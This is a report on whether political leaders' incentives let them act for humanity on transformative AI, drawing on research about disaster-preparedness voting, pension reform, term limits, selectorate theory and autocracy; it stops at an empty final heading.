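# Political leaders' incentives and whether they can act for humanity on transformative AI

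## What would it mean for a leader to put humanity first on AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wanted something broader than "superintelligence", which means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A system could remake the economy while still being worse than people at many things. The bar is still high, and Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Karnofsky meant something far greater than the business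 transformations consultants talk about, or cheap mass surveillance that might let an authoritarian government crush dissent permanently.

Companies build most of these systems, but only a government can make it a crime to train a powerful model without a licence, impose security rules on the laboratories, ban chip exports, decide what the army may do with AI, or sign a treaty. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists the main proposals, including licensing, controls on the inputs to AI, temporary or permanent pauses, and agreements between two or more states. Decisions this large tend to reach the head of government, who usually holds office for only a few years and answers to national voters, party allies, military officers or donors. Whether someone in that position can put humanity first depends partly on what humanity needs, which is less obvious than it sounds.

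### What humanity's good consists of

In this report, putting humanity first on AI means lowering the chance of catastrophe, spreading the benefits widely, and giving some weight to the interests of foreigners and people not yet born.

The first part is a global public good. Nobody in the world can be excluded from its benefits, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are examples. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety and finds the usual problem of free riding. Each company or state pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everybody, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and together they take too few precautions.

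AI's benefits are a different kind of good, which economists call a club good. One more user of a medical model takes little from the rest, but the owner can refuse access, as the owner of a satellite network can. Blomquist and colleagues point to the US restrictions of January 2025 on transferring AI technology abroad as a step towards a world of haves and have-nots. A leader could therefore do very well at preventing catastrophe but still share AI's benefits badly.

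John and MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that future people matter morally as much as the living, will probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one, and have essentially no political representation. No elected government could give future people's interests full weight. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe a policy that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. It would raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and fund sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, all for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. So it is hard to say more than that a leader should give future people some weight. Giving some weight to foreigners has a precedent, since the Biden administration counted harm to people abroad when it put a dollar value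 on the damage from carbon emissions.

Then there is the question of speed, where people who care about humanity disagree sharply. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. The simplest version of the argument gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at launch, launching now lengthens the expected life whenever

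(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research makes progress, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and much of its value comes from a short pause after the system exists, when researchers can test the real thing. The old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner than the young and comfortable.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400. If success adds only 20 years to a life, the same formula puts the acceptable risk at a third. The result also depends on who counts, because the model leaves out everyone who does not exist yet. Bostrom did count them in *Astronomical waste* (2003), and advised utilitarians to maximise safety rather than pace, even though each year of delay meant an enormous loss. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to the newer paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the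 case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself draws no policy from the model, and lists ways in which a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into the military or towards less scrupulous states.

A leader's preference for speed or caution therefore doesn't reveal their motives. Both camps can ask that leaders base the decision on the risks and benefits to everyone it affects, and that they change it when the evidence changes. Bostrom notes that safety tests are of little use unless decision-makers let the results affect deployment. A president who, because of an autumn election, approves a system that failed a safety test has let humanity down on either view.

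### The two gaps

Even if a leader knows what is best for humanity, the leader's own interest differs from it for two reasons. Most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to people in other countries, who cannot vote for the leader, and most of it comes after the leader has left office.

The gap in time helps cause short-termism, or giving less weight to later costs and benefits than the people affected by them would want. John and MacAskill say elected officials usually look two to five years ahead. They trace short-termism to what politicians know, what they want, and what their institutions reward or allow. They grant that some discounting is sensible, since a benefit thirty years away may never come. Discounting becomes a problem when it comes from the electoral calendar rather than from doubt about the benefit.

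These invented numbers show how the two gaps combine. A safety rule costs a country $10 billion now. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion by one percentage point, so the world's expected gain is $1 trillion. The country would suffer 4% of the harm, so its own expected gain is $40 billion. Only a fifth of the risk falls within the leader's term, which reduces the gain to $8 billion, less than the rule costs.

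| Whose gain counts | Expected gain | After the $10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | $1,000 billion | +$990 billion |
| The country, over the whole period of risk | $40 billion | +$30 billion |
| The country, within the leader's term | $8 billion | −$2 billion |

The country should adopt the rule, but its leader has no selfish reason to. This conflict can arise without anyone being malicious or foolish, and even if the leader believes every number in the table.

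A country that would bear less than 1% of the harm would lose money by acting alone, even over the whole period. Between 1% and 5%, the country would gain over the whole period but not within the leader's term, so the obstacle is the leader's short time horizon. Above 5%, the country would gain from the rule within the term. Large countries therefore face an easier problem, at least in theory. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth, which a single country would have reason to deflect at its own expense.

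AI is only partly like the asteroid. One good effort may be enough to find a better way to make models safe, which everyone can then copy. But keeping everyone from releasing a dangerous system looks more like eradicating smallpox, which in Barrett's account depended on the weakest link, because one neglected outbreak could have undone the whole campaign. For that problem, one country's rule may cut the risk by much less than a full point, and by even less if the work moves to a rival country.

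Sharing the cost would make the rule worthwhile even for a leader who was no wiser or kinder than before. If every country paid in proportion to the harm it would suffer, the country in the illustration would pay $0.4 billion and still gain $8 billion within the leader's term. Shulman and Thornley make the same point with a $1 trillion programme that is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures but worthwhile for a coalition that split the bill.

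Their main calculation is the closest thing to a real version of the table. They project that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by a steep 7% a year for ten years. The benefit comes to $646 billion, which exceeds the projected cost even though the calculation leaves out foreigners' lives. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

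The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure as a low bar, and think half a point is more likely, but nobody has measured it. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would cost more than it is worth. If they are roughly right, though, American interests alone would justify the money, so the United States' low spending on these risks can't be explained by the fact that some of the benefits go to people abroad. It can be explained by the delay before the benefits arrive. Their calculation puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefit at the end, when a president who took office at the start would be gone even after two full terms.

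Both calculations overstate a leader's incentive to reduce risk because they assume the leader will get political credit for it. A catastrophe that doesn't happen is hard to notice and harder to take credit for, so the political return on the $8 billion could be close to zero, depending on how voters behave.

### What leaders want, and how to tell

The leader described so far counts gains to the country up to the end of the term. Real leaders want various things, and the gaps differ depending on what they want.

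Some leaders want office. In the economist Anthony Downs's classic 1957 model, parties make policies to win elections. Such a leader would value the rule in the illustration only for the support it brings.

Other politicians seek office because they care about policy. *Policy Motivation and Party Differences in a Dynamic Spatial Model of Party Competition* (Chappell and Keech, 1986) reversed Downs's assumption and modelled parties that win elections in order to make policy. *Political Motivations* (Callander, 2008) modelled both types of candidate and found that those who want office have an advantage, but that those who care about policy still win a significant fraction of elections. This result is theoretical, and it doesn't show which policies the winners care about. A leader who sincerely wants national supremacy in AI is also policy-motivated, and may be worse for the world than a cynic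 who follows the polls.

A third kind of leader wants a place in history. This motive could in principle lead them to work for benefits that arrive after their term, since their reputation will outlast it. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US constitution in *Federalist 72*, called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" and thought it could move a leader to take on long, difficult projects for the public benefit. But his main point was that a leader who must leave office before the work is done may never begin it, because they would have to entrust the work, and their reputation with it, to successors who may be incompetent or hostile.

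Some modern evidence suggests that leaders care how people will remember them. *Political Legacies* (Fong, Malhotra and Margalit, 2019) analysed millions of comments in online forums and found that people often invoke past politicians when they argue about current events. In an experiment, invoking a politician made arguments more persuasive, especially bad ones, when people associated that politician with the subject. This gives politicians a reason to want a good legacy, but it doesn't show that they act on it. A working paper, also called *Political Legacies*, draws partly on surveys of political elites and reports that a lasting legacy is a key motivation of public officials. But few politicians would tell a researcher that they care only about the next election, so the surveys may overstate this motive. Wanting to be remembered also need not make leaders cautious, because a leader can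 expect to be remembered if their country builds the first superintelligence, but may have trouble proving that a disaster they prevented would have happened.

All three kinds of leader can give the same speech. Blomquist and colleagues fill an appendix with statements that treat AI safety as a global public good, and a politician can endorse any of them without losing anything, so an endorsement doesn't show that a leader is sincere. Leaders can show sincerity by giving up votes, donors, allies in the party, money for a favourite programme, or a weapon the generals wanted. The loss has to fall on the leader personally, and before events leave no other choice, so signing a pledge that binds only one's successors involves little sacrifice.

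This test is most informative when a leader accepted that the danger was serious and then had to choose what to give up. An act that helped humanity and also helped the leader at the next election is weak evidence about the leader's character. It may be strong evidence about the incentives, though, and good incentives are more dependable than good character. A leader who did nothing may have thought the danger was small, or agreed with Bostrom that waiting leads to more deaths.

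## Do elections punish leaders who prepare for distant dangers?

Researchers can partly measure how many votes a leader gains by preparing for disasters, because governments have spent money on floods, fires and hurricanes for decades, both before and after they strike. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared spending on relief and preparedness in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was money the federal government paid after a disaster, much of it directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

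They then estimated whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either kind of money in the three years before the election. Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between counties, the national mood in each election year, the damage each county had suffered, and the party's previous vote share there.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

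Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. The estimate was slightly below zero, and its margin of error allows for a small penalty but rules out a reward even a fifth as large as the one for relief. Voters didn't clearly punish presidents for preparing, but they seem to have ignored it, so a president who wants votes still has a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

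Healy and Malhotra found that even relief spending won votes only when it went to individuals. They detected no electoral gain from relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is collective, which may partly explain why voters respond differently to relief and preparedness.

These are correlations, and presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties that had supported the president's party received more of it, which is one reason the model had to control for earlier votes. The pattern also appears in France. Morvan and Paty (2023) found in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* that natural disasters hurt French mayors' chances of re-election. Prevention plans reduced the damage to town budgets, but voters didn't reward the mayors for them.

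This matters because preparedness seems to be a very good use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two presidential terms went with 0.105% less disaster damage in the following term. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a term, so the extra spending saved about $49.4 million. It cost $6.7 million, 1% of the $670 million the government spent on preparedness over two terms, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single term.

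A levee keeps working after that, though it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest, which over four years become factors of 1.26 and 1.17. Dividing each term's saving by both factors gives the value of the next term's saving, and the whole series adds up to

$7.37 ÷ (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15.

The margin of error on the 0.105% alone would allow this figure to be anywhere from about $3 to about $27. It's also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less than the last one, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. But even $3 back for every dollar is a good return, and the federal government was shifting away from preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5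 cents, and most of that went to fire department grants that had more to do with terrorism than with floods.

### Why a disaster that doesn't happen earns so little

Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters ignore preparedness because its benefits come too late, when another president can take the credit. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and they responded about as much to relief from the whole three years as to relief from the final year alone. They rewarded large projects no more than small ones. These tests are inconclusive because a levee finished before an election may not have been tested by a flood by then.

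A more basic difficulty is that voters can't see what would have happened without the preparation. A family that receives a cheque after a storm knows it is better off, but a family behind a new levee would have to know whether its house would have flooded without it. If the house stays dry, the levee may have held back a flood, the rain may not have come, or the levee may have been a waste of money.

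*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a model in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. This uncertainty is enough to produce too little prevention, even when voters are fully rational. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

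A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one leader in five is crooked and always builds a dam, because the contracts bring kickbacks. Honest leaders build only when a dam is needed, which is one term in five, and voters can't tell when that is. Out of 100 leaders, all 20 crooks build a dam, and so do 16 of the 80 honest leaders. A voter who sees a dam going up should think the leader is probably a crook, since 20 of the 36 builders are, and should vote for someone else. Honest leaders who want another term then stop building, even when the river is dangerous. Even voters who understand all this and know they are getting too few dams are right to distrust anyone who builds one.

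The penalty in the model is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters respond little to preparedness spending. If leaders avoid spending enough to make voters suspicious, there will be few cases of voters punishing them for overspending.

*Who Do You Trust?*, by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, tested whether people are suspicious in this way. In a laboratory game played for real money, citizens could contribute to prevent a simulated disaster, and a leader who knew the cost of prevention could exaggerate it. When the leader stood to profit from overpayment, citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, the players were thirty students in groups of five, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect is in an electorate. But it suggests that some opposition to prevention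 is a reasonable response to how governments handle the money, and would shrink if leaders had less chance to misuse it.

### What people want when researchers ask them

Healy and Malhotra concluded from election results that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But voters who value prevention can't reward a president for spending they never heard about. In several surveys since then, people have expressed much more support for prevention than the election results would suggest.

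Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the American public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and information about past disaster losses could raise support for preparedness. On average, people who learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. Legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness, but they said they were less responsive to voters' wishes about it than about relief. They also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. This suggests that some of the neglect of preparedness comes from politicians misjudging voters, which is easier to fix than voters not caring.

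In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, to see whether living through a disaster changes people's preferences. The median person gave about 48% to preparedness, while the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. People who had been through a disaster gave no more to preparedness than anyone else, whether the study measured exposure by their own accounts or by records of injuries and damage where they lived. More patient people gave slightly more to preparedness.

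Information had a clearer effect than experience. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of the sample that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who had read nothing about either policy gave preparedness an average of $44 million, and the group told about Katrina gave about $5 million more. Telling another group what relief could do made no difference. In a second experiment, people considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage and cost either $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. They were less willing to support it when it cost more.

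*Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2023) also tested information alone, this time about public health and COVID-19, in two online experiments with more than 3,400 people. Learning that preparedness works increased support for it, even among people who had thought public health programmes were ineffective. Neither study shows how long the effect lasts, or whether it would last through a campaign in which opponents presented their own figures.

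*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024; published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026) is the broadest challenge to Healy and Malhotra. In a 2021 national survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only modestly. A second survey in 2023 found the same preference, although enthusiasm for spending more on prevention had fallen by about 7 points on a 100-point scale as the pandemic receded.

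Gilens and colleagues also asked people to judge an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had increased spending on prevention or relief, and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. In others, the governor had refused to do so. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor about 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

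Actual referendums offer some evidence that voters support disaster prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on the subject that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. But if just one more of the 11 had failed, the approval rate for prevention would have been slightly below that average. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, when supporters had the best chance of winning.

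I'd be wrong to treat these results as a refutation of the earlier study, however.

People who judged the imaginary governor knew exactly how much the governor had spent on prevention, which real voters seldom know. Gilens and colleagues also note that prevention wins more support than relief when both are equally visible. In practice, relief is more visible because television crews cover it.

Public approval of a policy also doesn't help a leader win elections unless it changes votes. *Vaccines and the 2024 US Presidential Election* reports that 76.3% of voters in that election backed government support for safe and effective vaccines, but only 3.0% chose vaccines when asked to pick up to three issues that mattered to their vote. A president could therefore neglect vaccines and lose almost no votes.

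Leaders may be able to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, Project Impact, a programme run by the US disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in the counties involved than elsewhere. But FEMA had chosen the communities, so they may have differed in other ways. Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the 2026 article, is more confident. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. These conditions are hard to meet, particularly the first, which voters have trouble checking.

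### When elected governments do pay now for later

The preparedness money in Healy and Malhotra's data was small, about $195 million a year nationwide, and hardly anyone had a reason to fight it. Measures that impose large costs on identifiable people are harder to pass, but elected governments sometimes pass them. The political scientist Alan Jacobs tried to explain when they do so in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), a study of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over about a century.

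Jacobs argues that three conditions must hold together for a government to invest in the long term. It must feel safe enough electorally to survive voters' annoyance at the cost. It must be confident that the investment will produce the later benefits. And it must be able to get the policy past organised groups that would lose from it, which will otherwise block it or push the cost onto someone else. On this account, even a government that is safe from short-sighted voters may refuse to invest if it doubts the returns or if its opponents have a veto.

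Canada's 1998 pension reform shows that the conditions can occur together. Actuaries had warned that the public pension fund would run out by about 2015, and that contributions would eventually have to exceed 14% of covered earnings. The government instead raised contributions from about 6% to 9.9% over a few years and set up an independent board to invest the money. Workers and employers began paying more right away, mostly to fund pensions decades away.

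The governing Liberals could risk this because their opponents were split among several parties. The actuaries' forecasts gave ministers confidence that the problem was real, and the independent board made it less likely that a later government would divert the savings. Changes to the plan needed the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. Once the government had that consent, its majority in parliament let it pass the reform over the objections of British Columbia and Saskatchewan.

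Pensions are an unusually favourable case because everyone who will retire in thirty years is already alive, and actuaries can count them. It's also easier to see afterwards that a government felt secure than to say beforehand how secure it would need to feel.

### Leaders who can't run again

The evidence on term limits is less encouraging than we might expect if electoral safety helps leaders prepare for distant dangers. Leaders barred from running again have that safety, since voters can no longer punish them.

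In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Besley and Case compared US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who couldn't. When a term limit applied to a Democratic governor, taxes and spending rose and the state's income fell. Besley and Case take this as a sign that governors work harder on their reputations when they can run again. The study gives no reason to think the higher taxes paid for long-term projects.

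*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) measures misconduct more directly. Brazil's federal government audits towns chosen by lottery, and the paper uses the audit reports to calculate how much money was misappropriated. Mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27% less than mayors who couldn't. The difference was larger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption.

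Elections can also make leaders behave worse. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole (2019) model an official who spends on interest groups to show that she shares their concerns. If voters can't see how this spending affects the deficit, she runs a larger one than an official who doesn't face re-election. The prospect of an election may restrain her if voters can see the effect but don't know how inclined she is to spend.

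So a term limit removes the temptation to please voters with cheques, along with some of the pressure to be honest and competent. How leaders use that freedom depends on their own goals. A president who cares about the long run may use a final term to prepare for a catastrophe, while another may use it to reward friends. None of these studies measured prevention, so they don't show which is more common. Unlike a leader in a final term, the Canadian Liberals were safe for the time being but still had to answer to voters later.

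### Dangers that have never happened before

All the evidence so far concerns familiar dangers. Floods recur, and after enough of them a government can compare places that have levees with places that don't. Nobody can make that kind of comparison for a catastrophe caused by transformative AI, so some of these findings apply to AI better than others.

The lack of reward for prevention very probably extends to AI. Voters who can't tell whether a levee worked will find it even harder to tell whether a safety rule prevented an AI disaster that had never occurred anywhere. The suspicion in Gailmard and Patty's model should also extend to AI, and may be stronger. A leader who restricts AI companies in the name of safety could be protecting the public or protecting a favoured company from its competitors, and voters would have little evidence to tell which.

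Support for prevention in general might extend to new dangers, since Gilens and colleagues mostly asked about disasters without naming one. But when they asked people to write down what came to mind, the answers were largely about familiar natural and public health disasters. Experience of a disaster made no difference in Bechtel and Mannino's survey, which is encouraging because it suggests that people don't have to suffer a catastrophe before they will pay to prevent one.

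The information experiments are harder to apply to AI. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that past losses could persuade people, but an unprecedented danger has no past losses to cite. Bechtel and Mannino could describe the losses from Katrina and how much preparation might have reduced them. A similar claim about AI would depend on an assumption like Shulman and Thornley's about how much risk would fall, which an opponent could dispute without denying any known fact.

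For the same reason, Jacobs's condition about confidence in the returns is the hardest of the three to meet. A government with a large majority and the strength to defeat industry lobbyists can still hesitate because its experts disagree about whether the danger exists. The term-limit findings depend less on the type of danger, since they concern what leaders do when they no longer need votes.

A smaller disaster could provide some of the missing evidence. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, most of it for levees in the Central Valley. Experts had warned about those levees before Katrina. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, even though most of the spending would not directly protect the county. An AI accident in one country might likewise persuade voters in another to accept costs they had previously ignored.

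That support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, which accounts for some of the fall, but Healy and Malhotra conclude that even Katrina probably raised interest in preparedness only temporarily. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's defences. The work was due to be finished in 1978 but was still incomplete when Katrina hit.

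## What happens when leaders need fewer people to stay in power?

Even voters who overlook prevention have power over an elected leader, who needs the support of millions of them. Many rulers need the support of only a few dozen generals, party bosses or relatives. Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain how the number of supporters a leader needs affects policy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The same four political scientists had already published the core of the mathematics in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002).

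### Why a small coalition gets cash and a large one gets levees

The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs. In a mass democracy, *S* is the electorate, and the voting rules determine *W*. In a one-party state, *S* might be the party's members and *W* a small circle at the top. In selectorate theory, leaders want to stay in office because they can do little else without it. They can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone in the country, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to supporters, and they keep whatever is left.

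Suppose a leader has $1 billion, and spending it on flood defences would be worth $500 to each of the country's 50 million residents. A leader who needs only 100 supporters can instead give each of them $10 million, which they would all prefer to the flood defences. If the leader needs 10 million supporters, each would get only $100, so they would prefer the flood defences, and even an equally greedy leader would have reason to build them. Supporters' preferences switch at 2 million supporters, where an equal share of the money is worth exactly $500.

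In the full model, leaders buy both private rewards and public goods. Raising every supporter's private reward by a dollar costs *W* dollars, while a levee costs the same however many supporters live behind it. So as *W* grows, public goods take up a larger share of the leader's spending.

A small coalition may prefer cash to protection from an AI catastrophe, even though the catastrophe would kill a dictator's generals along with everyone else. Suppose the $1 billion would instead cut everyone's chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point. At $7 million a life, the figure Shulman and Thornley used for Americans, that reduction is worth $7,000 a person, so the leader would need about 143,000 supporters before it was worth more to each of them than an equal share of the money. Very rich people may value their own lives much more highly, but one of the 100 supporters would have to value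 theirs at $10 billion to turn down the $10 million.

Even a leader who needs 10 million citizens has no reason, in this theory, to protect foreigners.

### Why the supporters stay loyal

In the model, a leader can keep some of the $1 billion, even though a rival could offer all of it to those 100 supporters, because the supporters can't trust the rival to keep them on. Once in power, the rival will form a lasting coalition from the people they like best. A defector can't know beforehand whether they will be included, and has a *W*/*S* chance of it.

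A simplified version, with private rewards only, shows how much this is worth to the leader. Call the yearly budget *R* and the amount the leader spends on supporters *m*, and suppose supporters value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A loyal supporter receives *m*/*W* every year. A defector receives *R*/*W* once, and then has only a *W*/*S* chance of receiving *m*/*W* in each later year. The two are equally attractive when

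*m* = *R* × (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × *W*/*S*).

A leader with 100 supporters in a selectorate of 10,000 spends about $101 million a year and keeps $899 million. If the selectorate has only 200 members, a supporter who defects has an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so the leader has to spend $182 million. A big ruling party full of ambitious members is therefore useful to a dictator, because the inner circle can see how many people could replace them.

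Patience among the supporters makes things worse, because an inner circle that thinks decades ahead may be cheaper to keep. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that if they are right, "patience is not a virtue". If supporters valued next year's dollar at only 50 cents, they would fear losing future rewards less, and the leader would have to spend about $503 million.

The leader does best with a small *W* and a large *S*, while everyone outside the coalition does better when *W* is large. So a leader who can stay in power with fewer supporters has a motive to do so.

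### Is it really the number of supporters that matters?

The 2003 book tested the theory on dozens of outcomes, from school enrolment to war, and reported strong support. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a serious mistake in the book's statistics.

Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the book had to separate the effect of coalition size (*W*) from the effects of everything else about democracy. It replaced each country's democracy score with the part of the score that *W* couldn't predict. This method attributes to *W* everything the two have in common, and gives the same estimate for *W* as leaving democracy out altogether. When Clarke and Stone used the real scores instead, 28 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The book had claimed that moving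 from the smallest coalition to the largest added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times Clarke and Stone's estimate.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests without the faulty step. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

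The reply successfully answers the worst of the criticism of the theory, but the measurements remain weak. In the book's data, *W* can take only five values and comes largely from the same sources as the democracy scores. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* doubts that "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful terms in autocracies where no formal rules determine who takes over.

Both sides can accept that democracies tend to provide more public goods. They disagree about whether this is because leaders need more people to stay in power or because of something else, such as a free press or independent courts. This is the most important part of the dispute for AI, because a new technology might reduce the number of people a leader needs while leaving the courts and newspapers in place. If the theory is right, policy would start to serve fewer people even with those institutions intact.

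### The case for a secure autocrat

An autocrat who expects to rule for thirty years doesn't have to worry about an election next autumn. Mancur Olson took this argument for autocracy seriously. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with an Italian villager who favoured monarchy because the king owns the country and will repair it, as a householder repairs bad wiring.

A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a "stationary bandit" expects to collect again every year, so he takes only part of what people produce, protects them from other thieves, and pays for public goods that make them more productive. If he takes a third of national income in tax, he'll keep spending on public goods until his last dollar raises that income by only three dollars, of which he collects one. Olson found a real case in 1920s China, where the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people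 heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

The hypothetical safety rule described earlier cost $10 billion and saved the country $40 billion, but an elected leader would not want it because too little of the saving came within the leader's term. If the harm were entirely lost income, a secure autocrat who collected a third of national income would expect to save $13.3 billion and would adopt the rule. He would still ignore the $960 billion saved by other countries, and he would reject the rule if he collected less than a quarter of national income.

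Security is hard to achieve under an autocrat. A ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he could collect on it that year. Even a ruler who means to be patient can't prove it, because no court is strong enough to hold him to a promise. Nor can he guarantee an orderly succession, since anyone with the independent power to install the next ruler could also remove him. Olson concedes that elected leaders may be even more short-sighted than autocrats, but in a secure democracy the courts and contracts outlast them. A democratic majority also loses more than an autocrat does when the economy shrinks, because its members earn wages as well as controlling the taxes.

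The record on growth mostly favours democracy. Olson observed that a poor country with a strong dictator and good policies can grow extraordinarily fast, but only for the reigns of one or two dictators. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites an estimate by Acemoglu and co-authors that income per head rises by about 20% after a country becomes a democracy. South Korea and Taiwan are hard to reconcile with selectorate theory, since both grew quickly and educated most of their people under authoritarian governments. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines the theory against East Asian states of this kind. We also can't infer from averages across countries whether a particular autocrat will be patient.

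Famine is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers who expect to stay in power will protect the people they tax. Mao Zedong had good reason to expect to rule China for life, yet the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had greatly exaggerated their harvests, and contradicting them was dangerous. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report the hunger and opponents use it against the government. He also pointed out that democratic India tolerated chronic malnutrition, which is less dramatic and loses governments fewer votes.

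Deaths from natural disasters fit the same pattern. The economist Matthew Kahn found in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) that democracies suffered fewer of them. But democracies also differ from autocracies in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about leaders' incentives than it looks.

The ruler Olson describes will fix a problem only if someone tells him about it. People who owe him their jobs have a reason to keep quiet, which would matter a great deal if the problem were in an AI project he had personally championed. Von Knebel suggests that AI could help autocrats process information, which has been one of their main weaknesses. Such AI might have given Mao more accurate figures for the grain harvest, but a ruler who dislikes bad news can ignore it from a machine as easily as from an official.

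### If machines replace the supporters

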